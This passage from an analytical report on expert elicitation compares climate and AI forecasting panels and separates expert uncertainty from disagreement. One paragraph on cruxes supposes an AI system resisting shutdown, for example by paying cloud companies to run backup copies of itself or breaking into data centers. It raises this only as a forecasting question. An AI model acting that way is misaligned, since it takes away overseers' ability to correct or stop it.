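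Defenders of pooling can answer some of these objections. Averaging gives a lower expected squared error than picking one expert at random, whatever the reason for the disagreement. A full pooled distribution also keeps both groups' views, so a planner who looked at its upper end would not build for the average. Real experts also know about rival theories. If each of the 18 thought there was a 10% chance that the two were right, their own distributions would have long upper tails, and inviting more people like them would not lower the pooled 95th percentile much. Careful interviewers try to bring out such doubts by having experts explain how they could be wrong.

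Keith's alternative was to work through the decision separately for each expert. If every expert's distribution supports building the same wall, the city doesn't need to average them. If the walls differ, the city knows which disagreement matters and can ask about it. It still has to settle on one wall, which requires some judgment about how likely each theory is. Keith's argument is a reason to make that judgment openly, instead of letting the choice of which experts to interview determine the weight each theory gets.

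### One curve for the ice sheets

Planners who build sea walls need to know about unlikely but very large rises in sea level, and ice sheet models are too limited to give reliable figures for them. In 2013, Bamber and Willy Aspinall published a study that combined 13 experts' answers about Greenland and Antarctica, weighting the experts by their performance on test questions. The combined median estimate was that the ice sheets would add 29 cm to sea level by 2100, and the 95th percentile was 84 cm.

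A 2015 reanalysis objected that the combined figures did not show how strongly the experts had disagreed, especially about the upper end. It gave all the experts equal weight and put the 95th percentile at 53 cm, with a middle range of 38 to 77 cm across the experts. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on "How to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise"* that the new method amounted to averaging quantiles, which had performed badly in 18 of 33 expert panels. They added that the team would have gone back to the experts if two schools of thought had given ranges that did not overlap, but this had not happened.

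Averaging quantiles is a poor way to estimate an extreme, for the reasons Cooke has given elsewhere, so the 53 cm figure is doubtful. But showing how much the experts differed about the extreme was useful, and the original paper could have done so without changing its estimate.

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, repeated the exercise with the 22 experts from the 2018 workshops. The team fixed the path of global temperature in advance so that the answers would reflect views about ice, not emissions. If warming reaches 5°C by 2100, the combined distribution for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise has a median of 51 cm and a 95th percentile of 178 cm, compared with 26 cm and 81 cm at 2°C. Total sea-level rise at 5°C, which also includes the expansion of warming seawater, melting mountain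 glaciers and changes in water stored on land, has a median of 111 cm and a 95th percentile of 238 cm.

The upper tail of that curve depends on different ice from the middle. Greenland contributes most in the average outcome, but West Antarctica dominates the worst ones:

| Average contribution by 2100 at 5°C (cm) | All outcomes | Outcomes above the median | Worst tenth of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
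| Greenland | 33 | 49 | 60 |
| West Antarctica | 27 | 44 | 95 |
| East Antarctica | 6 | 13 | 39 |
| All ice sheets | 67 | 106 | 194 |

(Totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.)

Bamber and colleagues think the Antarctic share grows because parts of the ice sheet rest on ground below sea level and could become unstable. Ordinary melting and snowfall would produce a moderate rise in sea level, but a very large one probably needs fast, self-reinforcing retreat. One proposed mechanism is marine ice cliff instability, in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight once the floating shelf in front of them has gone. The team suspects that new studies of this mechanism and of past warm periods partly explain why the experts' estimates rose so much after 2013. The estimates may therefore have risen together because the experts had read the same papers.

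The tail also depends on whether bad outcomes occur together. If the three ice sheets behaved independently, extreme losses from all of them at once would be very rare. The team asked each expert about dependence, for example how likely Greenland's meltwater runoff was to exceed its 95th percentile if the flow of its ice into the sea had exceeded its own. Including the answers raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

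Finally, the tail depends on which experts count. The team gave no weight to experts who did too badly on the 16 test questions. This excluded 12 of the 20 experts in the analysis, and two of the remaining eight received 58% of the total weight. Weighting the eight equally would have changed the result very little, but weighting all 20 equally would have raised the average contribution at 5°C from 56 to 86 cm in the team's simpler calculation. That calculation left out the current rate of loss and treated the ice sheets as independent, though dependence between them does not affect averages.

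The best-scoring experts from the two workshops agreed more closely on the median than on the high end. The Americans' combined median was 48 cm and the Europeans' was 42 cm, but their 95th percentiles were 157 cm and 198 cm. The pooled curve gives planners one high-end figure and does not show this difference.

The experts in the study also estimated how much of the recent ice loss came from natural fluctuations and how much from outside causes such as global warming. For Greenland, 18 of the 22 attributed it largely or entirely to outside causes. They disagreed about West Antarctica, where seven favored natural fluctuations, seven favored outside causes and eight split the two evenly. Four experts attributed all of the West Antarctic loss to natural fluctuations and another four attributed none of it to them, but the average answer was 51% natural, which reads like a consensus that both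 causes matter equally.

The disagreement about what caused the recent ice loss matters because West Antarctica supplies about half of the sea level rise in the worst outcomes. An expert who thinks the loss is a fluctuation has less reason to extrapolate it than one who thinks warming has already destabilized the ice. In 2016 Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke proposed looking for schools of thought whose ranges do not overlap. That test could miss a disagreement like this, because the two groups' ranges for future sea level may well overlap. But Bamber's team published the individual answers on causes in the supplement, so readers can apply Keith's argument to them.

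### How the IPCC used the experts' answers

In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projected a likely sea level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 meters by 2100 under the highest emissions. That range included only the ice processes in which the IPCC had at least medium confidence, so it left out the estimates from Bamber's workshops. The IPCC added that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 meters.

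The IPCC reported the rival estimates of sea-level rise separately instead of averaging them. One chart has separate bars for the standard models, models that include collapsing ice cliffs, the workshop experts and a survey of sea-level specialists, with lighter shading for low-confidence estimates. The IPCC describes the differences between the bars as deep uncertainty, a situation in which experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. Here they disagreed mainly about which models to use. Another chart marks the high-end case with a dashed line, outside the likely range.

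This is similar to what Morgan and Keith did, except that each bar stands for a method rather than a person. Readers can see that the methods disagree, but they can't see the disagreement among the workshop experts, because the IPCC used the experts' combined distribution.

Cooke, whose weighting method the workshops used, complains in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change* (2014) that people often invoke deep uncertainty as a reason not to give probabilities at all. A low-confidence line gives a planner a height but not the chance that the sea will reach it. But van de Wal and colleagues (2022) warn that some single distributions, such as those that take Antarctica's contribution from one study, suggest more confidence than the physics justifies.

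Horton and Grandey write that planners struggle to decide when to rely on models and when on experts. Their solution is to merge the two into one distribution, which puts sea-level rise by 2100 under high emissions very likely between 0.5 and 1.9 meters. This is easier to use than four bars and gives planners a single high-end figure. But the merged range no longer shows that its upper part comes mainly from the experts, so planners would be better off with both the merged range and the bars.

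### What carries over to AI

Climate scientists may disagree about clouds or ice cliffs, but they accept the same laws of energy and motion, which limits how far apart they can be. They also have records of past climates and decades of measurements. AI forecasters have no comparable theory of how abilities grow or how systems cause harm. An analyst can write test questions for them about computing costs or test scores, but not about past AI catastrophes. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, cautions that on some topics nobody has the knowledge to make informed predictions. Some questions about AI may be of this kind, although the ice-sheet experts had only about 25 years of satellite records and still produced estimates that planners could use.

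Climate also changes more slowly than AI, and the quantities experts estimate stay the same. Climate sensitivity meant the same thing to the 14 scientists in 2010 as to the 16 in 1995, so researchers can compare the answers and keep adding evidence. *A network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity* (2024) notes that the IPCC's latest range is narrower than the previous one because assessors combined several lines of evidence, even though climate models' estimates have not converged. The narrower range did not come from averaging opinions. An AI expert who estimates the risk from the most advanced systems may be judging quite different systems two years later.

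But most of the interview procedure does not depend on physics. A panel on AI can ask each expert for extreme values before a best guess, and collect a full probability distribution from each. It can also fix conditions such as safety rules in advance, as Bamber's team did with temperature, so that experts who expect different rules do not seem to disagree about the technology. And it can ask for the reasons behind each answer. Keith's argument requires this, because nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether answers differ because of rival models or noise.

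Experts' impressions of one another are a poor substitute for asking each of them. In *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*, Wynes, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked 211 IPCC authors what they expected of future emissions and warming, and what they thought their colleagues believed. Those with extreme views tended to overestimate how close their own estimates were to the average. An official who asks one prominent AI researcher what the field thinks may get a similarly skewed answer, even if the researcher is trying to be fair.

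## Panels that forecast AI progress

AI forecasters lack the shared physics and long records that climate scientists rely on, but researchers can question them more often and check their forecasts against events sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute has done both since June 2025 with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers five or six questions about AI roughly every month.

The first three surveys received answers from 339 experts: 119 AI policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The institute also asks the same questions to 60 superforecasters, who forecast very accurately in past tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the public.

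Experts can win prizes for accuracy, and the scoring rule rewards honest ranges. For a 25th percentile, the penalty grows three times as fast when the outcome is below the expert's figure as when it is above, so experts score best by giving the figure they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. However, Murphy and colleagues note that if only the top scorers win large prizes, some people may give more extreme forecasts than they believe, which would exaggerate how much the panel disagrees.

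### Half uncertainty, half disagreement

The median forecast was that generative AI will assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. This is wider than the middle half of the experts' medians (9% to 30%) and the typical expert's own range (9% to 28%), because pooling combines disagreement among experts with each expert's own uncertainty.

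By the law of total variance, uncertainty makes up 53% of the pool's variance and disagreement 47%. The pool's standard deviation is 22 percentage points, which works out at about 16 points of uncertainty and 15 of disagreement. (Variances add up, but standard deviations don't.)

The panel also answered this question for the end of 2025, only months ahead. The standard deviation was then 5.7 points, and uncertainty made up 65% of the variance. Moving the date to 2030 therefore multiplied uncertainty by about 3.5 and disagreement by about 4.5. For sales of drugs discovered with AI, disagreement had the larger share at first and lost some of it as the date moved out:

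| Forecast | Middle half of the pool | Share from uncertainty | Share from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 7.3–34.6% | 53% | 47% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2027 | 2.7–20.1% | 53% | 47% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 6.9–46.2% | 53% | 47% |
| Share of new US drug sales from AI discoveries, 2027 | 1.1–6.8% | 41% | 59% |
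| Share of new US drug sales from AI discoveries, 2030 | 2.4–15.7% | 41% | 59% |
| Share of new US drug sales from AI discoveries, 2040 | 8.4–53.8% | 48% | 52% |

Across all the questions that asked for ranges, uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement for 51%.

Professional background explains little of the disagreement. Computer scientists, economists, company employees and policy researchers gave similar forecasts as groups, and the differences were rarely statistically significant, so an official can't resolve the disagreement by choosing which profession to trust. Individual experts were far apart in their written reasons. One saw "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", while another called the scenario of rapid progress "unhinged".

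The split also depends on who joins the panel. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. Murphy's team weighted the answers to match the invitation list, and the main results hardly changed. But heads of AI companies have forecast much faster progress than the median expert. If a regulator added several of them to the panel, measured disagreement would probably rise even though no one had learned anything new about AI.

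### What the fitting step assumes

Three percentiles do not determine a whole distribution, so the researchers have to choose a shape. They use the beta distribution for quantities with a lower and an upper limit, such as percentages, and the gamma distribution for quantities with a single limit, such as dollars invested. A computer then adjusts the curve until its quartiles are as close as possible to the expert's three numbers.

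The curve is a guess outside the middle half, because the panel gave no figures below the 25th percentile or above the 75th. Murphy and colleagues warn that the results may be less reliable there. This affects the split between uncertainty and disagreement, because variance depends heavily on the tails. A normal distribution and one with fatter tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) can both match an expert's three percentiles, but the second has 2.3 times the variance. If every expert had the fatter tails, a split of 49% uncertainty and 51% disagreement would become 69% and 31%.

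The panel's actual curves have different shapes, so these numbers only illustrate the problem, but they are a reason to treat "about half" as a rough result. The two simpler ranges, from the experts' medians and from their typical quartiles, need no assumption about tails, and a careful report would print them next to the split.

An older survey suggests how much an analyst's choices can affect a forecast. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but didn't give an even chance that every occupation would be fully automated until 2116. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap probably has more to do with the wording of the questions than with beliefs about AI.

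In a 2024 reanalysis of that survey, Adamczewski examined the choices analysts make after collecting the answers, such as which curve to fit and how to average the experts' forecasts. The estimated chance of full automation reaches 20% in 2048 under one set of choices and in 2031 under another. That 17-year gap comes from the analyst's choices, not from the experts' uncertainty or disagreement. Disagreement among the researchers was larger still, with the middle half giving full automation by 2048 chances ranging from 1% to 60%.

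These answers are now mainly of historical interest because they predate three years of fast progress. But the analyst's choices affect any survey that collects a few points from each expert.

### When experts answer different questions

Some apparent disagreement comes from people reading a question differently. When the monthly panel asked about the use of AI in school classrooms, forecasters read the question in opposite ways, so Murphy and colleagues left it out of the analysis.

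The 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 will best match a "rapid" scenario has a subtler problem. The online essay *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the survey asked experts to forecast what percentage of panelists will choose "rapid" in 2030, not how likely rapid progress is. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23%. An expert who sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everybody will call it rapid would give the same answer, despite being uncertain about AI progress.

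The essay also argues that many respondents probably misunderstood the question. If so, some answers are forecasts of votes and others are probabilities, and nobody can say how much of their spread reflects disagreement about AI. The 23% is therefore a poor basis for policy, even if its confidence interval is narrow.

### The first outcomes

Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, 277 experts in the panel's second survey estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). Their median estimate for 2030 was 20%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 10% to 50%. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six problems that were still open at the time of the survey.

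When an event happens that a panel gave a 20% chance, there is reason to trust some members more than others. An expert who said 50% gave the event five times the probability of one who said 10%. If a regulator had thought both equally likely to be right, the odds should now be 5 to 1 in favor of the first, which is a probability of 83%. The event does not show that the panel was badly calibrated, because one in five events with a 20% chance should happen.

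The timing of the solution is more surprising than the solution itself. If the chance of a solution were constant over time, a 20% chance by the end of 2030 would imply only about a 5% chance within 14 months. The 50% given by one expert would imply about 14%, and the 10% given by another about 2%. Most experts presumably expected AI to improve over the period, so they would have given the first 14 months an even lower chance. This suggests that the typical expert underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics, though a single case is not conclusive.

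More outcomes would make it easier to judge a panel's calibration. If the panel gave 20% to each of 20 unrelated events and ten of them happened, there would be strong reason to doubt its calibration, because a well-calibrated panel would see ten or more happen only about 1 time in 400. But the events in AI forecasts are rarely unrelated. One unexpected training method could bring forward results in mathematics, programming and biology together, so ten early surprises might reflect a single mistake that all the experts shared.

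Accurate forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics are also weak evidence that an expert can forecast its adoption. An expert who was right about AI and the Riemann hypothesis could still be far too optimistic about its use in offices, because a proof is finished when others have checked it, while the share of work hours that AI assists depends on employers, habits and regulation.

Another forecast was nearly reached while the survey was still open. The research organization METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. The panel forecast the longest tasks on which any model would succeed 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*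 (2026) reports that on May 8, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four fifths of the forecast rise had occurred in under three weeks.

Forecasters have also expected too much. The AI Futures Project scored 413 people's forecasts for 2025, and its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes errors in both directions. The combined forecast underestimated AI's progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, but overestimated the growth in public attention to AI. Jonas Vollmer, a staff member who came tenth, scored worst on forecasting a programming test, having predicted more progress than occurred.

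### How the same people changed their minds

Because the panel surveys the same people repeatedly, researchers can tell whether results shifted because panelists changed their minds or because the membership changed. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

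Among the experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The share of these experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, so the panel agreed more on this point. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than a level and 11% went down by more than a level.

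This convergence is hard to interpret because the experts may have learned from the same strong evidence or read the same news. A regulator could find out which by asking what changed each person's mind, and the panel collects written reasons.

The institute's post on these results reports how unsure a typical expert is but not the range of expert opinion, and a hurried reader would probably mistake the first for the second. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The 26 years between 2039 and 2065 reflect a typical expert's uncertainty.

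Good Judgment, the company that manages the superforecasters, made a related complaint in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). It objected that the institute's short post on an earlier survey left out nuance from the full report. The survey asked when AI would beat superforecasters at their own work, so the company has a stake in the answer. But the objection matters, because policymakers are more likely to read the post than the report.

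### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Experts who give different forecasts of economic growth may disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI will do to the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) designed the survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* to separate these two sources of disagreement. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

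Participants read descriptions of three possible states of AI in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

On average, the economists gave these scenarios chances of 39%, 47% and 14%. They disagreed considerably, with a quarter of them putting the slow scenario at 17% or less and another quarter putting it at 60% or more.

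Participants then forecast the economy overall and in each scenario. The economists' median forecast for yearly US growth over the five years to 2030 was 2.5%, and the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 2% to 3%. Under rapid progress, the median was 3.3% and the middle half ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%. The economists agreed fairly closely about growth overall but much less about growth under rapid progress.

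To split the spread, Karger and colleagues fitted a distribution to each economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, overall and for the rapid scenario, then worked out what the economist must believe about the slow and moderate scenarios together. For 11% to 21% of the forecasts, depending on the question, no possible beliefs fit, so the researchers dropped those forecasts. For example, an economist might give the rapid scenario a 50% chance and a standard deviation of 4 points, but state an overall standard deviation of 2 points. The rapid scenario alone would contribute a variance of at least 8, more than the overall variance of 4.

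The law of total variance, applied twice, then divides the spread into four parts:

| Economists' forecast | Uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement within a scenario | Uncertainty about which scenario | Disagreement about which scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Economic growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Labor force participation, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
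| Labor force participation, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Wealth share of the richest 10%, 2030 | 80.1% | 13.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| Wealth share of the richest 10%, 2050 | 79.0% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

(Labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.)

Only the second and fourth parts are disagreement. For growth in 2030, disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy accounts for 16.1% of the variance, and disagreement about how capable AI will be accounts for 0.3%. These correspond to standard deviations of about 0.6 and 0.08 percentage points of growth. The economists do disagree about the odds of rapid progress, but their pooled growth forecasts for the scenarios are only about one percentage point apart, so even large disagreement changes the growth forecast very little.

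Uncertainty makes up over 80% of the variance here, compared with about half on the monthly panel, although the two studies share several researchers. The questions probably explain most of the difference. Growth has stayed in a narrow band for decades, so most economists start from about 2.5%, but forecasters have almost no history to go on for the use of AI at work. The survey also displayed past growth prominently, and the researchers think some participants may have relied on it too much. The same experts can therefore be mostly unsure about one question and mostly disagree about another.

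### The contrary view

Tom Cunningham, an economist who compared published forecasts of AI and growth, concluded the opposite. In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, he wrote that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, forecasters mostly accept the same economic reasoning but differ about how fast AI will improve.

The forecasts compared in Cunningham (2025), *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, are much further apart than the economists' answers. They include an estimate by Goldman Sachs economists that AI will add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth and another, by three academic economists, of 2.8 points. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) cites a wider range of forecasts, from 0.1% to 30% a year, which differ by nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

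Both findings may be right about the people they describe. Someone who expects growth of 30% is almost certainly imagining AI that does nearly all work, including research, while someone who expects 0.1% is imagining a modest extension of today's tools. Their disagreement is probably mostly about AI. Few of the 69 economists held such extreme views, and the researchers cut off the economists' growth distributions at 10% to stop outliers from dominating the pooled figures. They acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may miss the most extreme views.

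Their result also has a weakness that favors Cunningham. Two people forecasting under "rapid" progress can picture different machines. For example, one might imagine brilliant software and clumsy robots, and the other might imagine both working well. The calculation would count any resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because the forecasters' written reasons suggest that those who departed from the descriptions did so in similar ways.

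Economists can also disagree within a scenario for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. If two economists agree about AI but one expects more immigration, their growth forecasts will differ in every scenario. About two thirds of the 16.1% comes from the slow and moderate scenarios, where such differences probably matter more. The study shows that economists' growth forecasts don't depend mainly on their views about the speed of AI, but the remaining disagreement may not all be about what AI will do.

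Some later evidence supports Karger and colleagues. When the monthly panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, its members considered rapid progress more likely than the first sample had, but their economic forecasts were nearly the same.

### Which question a policymaker should study

The four-part split gives a rough idea of how much research could reduce the uncertainty. If a government learned for certain which of the three scenarios would happen, the standard deviation of the economists' pooled forecast for growth in 2030 would fall, on average, only from 1.49 points to about 1.46. If the economists instead settled all their disagreements but each stayed as unsure as before, it would fall to about 1.37. Both reductions are small because most of the spread is uncertainty that every economist shares.

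The case for research is stronger for labor force participation in 2050. Settling the disagreements would cut the standard deviation from 6.7 points to about 5.2, while knowing the scenario would cut it only to about 6.6. A labor ministry would therefore do better to study what happens to workers when firms adopt AI than to pay for more forecasts of AI's abilities.

One group of researchers found that employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to others. Another found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to which firms had adopted AI. If other economic changes caused the decline, the ministry should expect AI to have a smaller effect on jobs and look for another cause. Data connecting each worker's employment to their employer's use of AI, as in the Danish study, could help settle this in more countries.

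Even when an uncertainty accounts for a large share of the variance, studying it is useful only if the result could change a decision, as in the earlier example of the safety rule. About 72% of the economists supported retraining for workers who lose jobs to automation. A ministry that would pay for retraining whatever the study found would gain nothing by waiting for it. Support for a guaranteed income was weaker, at 37%, and some participants wrote that rapid progress would make it inevitable. Finding out how many jobs AI removes could matter a great deal for that decision.

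The finding also applies only to the quantities in the survey. A regulator who must decide whether a new model is too dangerous to release needs to know what the model can do, even if it would barely affect growth. The speed of AI progress also matters more for some economic and social outcomes than for others. In June and July 2026, the monthly panel forecast deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050. The median was 1.65 million if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The median forecast for life satisfaction was almost the same across the scenarios. Medians don't show how much the experts disagreed, but these suggest that a health agency has more reason than a finance ministry to ask how fast AI is improving.

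### Estimates tied to a test score

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025) applies a similar method to harm from AI. It divides attacks such as ransomware into steps, and experts estimate how much a model with a given score on a test of hacking skill would help criminals with each step. Because the score is fixed in advance, experts who expect AI to progress at different rates can answer the same question. When a new model is tested, a regulator can look up the estimate for its score without needing a forecast of when models would reach it.

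Experts in this study whose estimates were far from the group's did not reliably give wider ranges. A single distant estimate with a narrow range could therefore come from an expert who knows something the others don't or from one who is always too sure.

A regulator can more easily tell whether an expert's narrow range reflects knowledge or habit when the same expert answers many questions. If the expert's ranges are narrow on every step of an attack, including steps outside their specialty, the narrowness is probably a habit. If the range is narrow only on the step the expert works on, it more likely reflects knowledge, and the regulator should ask what the expert has seen. The regulator cannot make this check from a summary that gives only the group's average for each step.

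## Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe

Researchers have asked experts several times how likely AI is to cause human extinction or another catastrophe, usually collecting one probability from each person. The spread of the answers measures how much the experts disagree, but not how confident each expert is in their estimate.

An expert's probability distribution for an event that either happens or doesn't is a single number, so two people can give the same answer on very different grounds. Suppose two engineers both say a dam has a 10% chance of failing. One has the records of 100 similar dams, ten of which failed. The other knows almost nothing about dams and chose a number that sounded cautious. If another dam of the same type fails tomorrow, the first engineer should raise the estimate to about 11%, while the second might raise it to 50%. One way to measure how firmly someone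 holds a probability is therefore to ask how much they would change it if they learned a particular fact.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups of participants, superforecasters and experts on subjects relevant to human survival. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high.

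Later papers quote different figures from these results. Saeri and colleagues write that the tournament's forecasters estimated roughly 3%, which is the AI experts' figure, while Lohn quotes the superforecasters' 0.38%. An official who read only one of these papers would not learn that the two groups disagreed.

Nobody can score forecasts for 2100 yet, so the organizers also had participants predict one another's answers. Participants who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were about the long run. Their own forecasts were extreme for the distant future but not for the next few years, so testing their short-range forecasts would reveal little about whether their long-range ones are sound.

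### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned forecasters

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 with 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and 11 who were concerned about one. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

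For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

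| Median estimate | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, before the debate | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, after the debate | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm from AI within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Papers also quote these medians differently. Lohn uses the figures from before the debate, which differ by a factor of 250, while the report's abstract gives those from after it, which differ by a factor of about 170. Lohn also sometimes describes the earlier figures as estimates of the probability of extinction, but extinction is only one part of the definition, and someone could consistently think it much less likely than a permanent collapse.

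The concerned group's median estimate fell by five percentage points, but the debate may not have been the cause. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the political and public attention that AI risk began to receive after OpenAI released GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap.

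The researchers chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how much experts disagree in general. An average across the groups would also mean little. The mean of the two final medians is 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 1.7%.

The two groups were much closer on the question about the next thousand years, which covered extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. So the skeptics did not think AI was safe, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". A briefing that gave only "0.12% versus 20%" would hide this. But it is unclear from the answers whether the longer period or the inclusion of milder outcomes brought the groups closer.

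### Questions that would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, which are questions that will be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change participants' estimates for 2100. As an example of a useful crux, they describe a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the person's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if not, it rises to 29.7%. For a skeptic who puts the risk at 1%, a similarly useful crux might raise the estimate to 3.37% or lower it to 0.41%.

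Such answers roughly measure how firmly each person holds their estimate, which the estimate alone doesn't show. For at least half the participants in each group, the researchers found a question whose answer would be at least 5% to 10% as informative as knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe.

The cruxes did much less to bring the groups together. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators such as METR would find, before 2030, that AI systems could act independently in dangerous ways, for example by resisting shutdown outside a controlled environment. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

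Evidence can change two forecasters' minds without, on average, bringing them closer. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20%, a skeptic puts it at 1%, and both think some earlier event is 50% likely. If the event happens, they move to 26% and 1.5%, and if it doesn't, to 14% and 0.5%. The gap becomes 24.5 or 13.5 points, which averages 19, the same as before. As long as the concerned forecaster remains the more worried of the two, learning whether an event happens narrows the gap on average only if they disagreed about how likely it was. If the concerned forecaster had thought the event 80% likely and the skeptic 20%, learning the outcome could narrow the gap considerably. Forecasters who disagree about the risk by 2100 but expect much the same events by 2030 therefore can't expect to settle their disagreement by waiting until then.

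A crux also needs precise wording. A system might resist shutdown by paying several cloud companies to run backup copies of itself, or by breaking into secured data centers, which is much harder. If the wording doesn't specify which of these counts, two forecasters could agree about the technology and still disagree on whether the event had happened.

For both groups, one highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people expect their peers to react to important new evidence, but can't rule out social pressure.

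### What 21.5% means

The study by Saeri and colleagues, which MIT led and published in June 2026, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and comments, and then answer again. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

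The answers therefore show how unsure each expert was about the severity of the harm, but not how confident an expert who gave 10 points to "catastrophic" was in that number.

For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was 21.5%, printed as "21.5% [16.9, 26.4]". The bracket is the confidence interval of the average, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for the range of the experts' estimates. The labels add to the confusion, because the main paper calls the brackets confidence intervals while the supplement calls them credible intervals, a term that usually means a range in which someone is 95% sure the true value lies. MIT's *Delphi findings*, a guide to the project's charts, describes the figures as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic", but the experts divided points among the severity levels instead of choosing one.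 If 21.5% of them had chosen "catastrophic" and the rest something milder, they would be far more divided than if each had given it 21.5 points.

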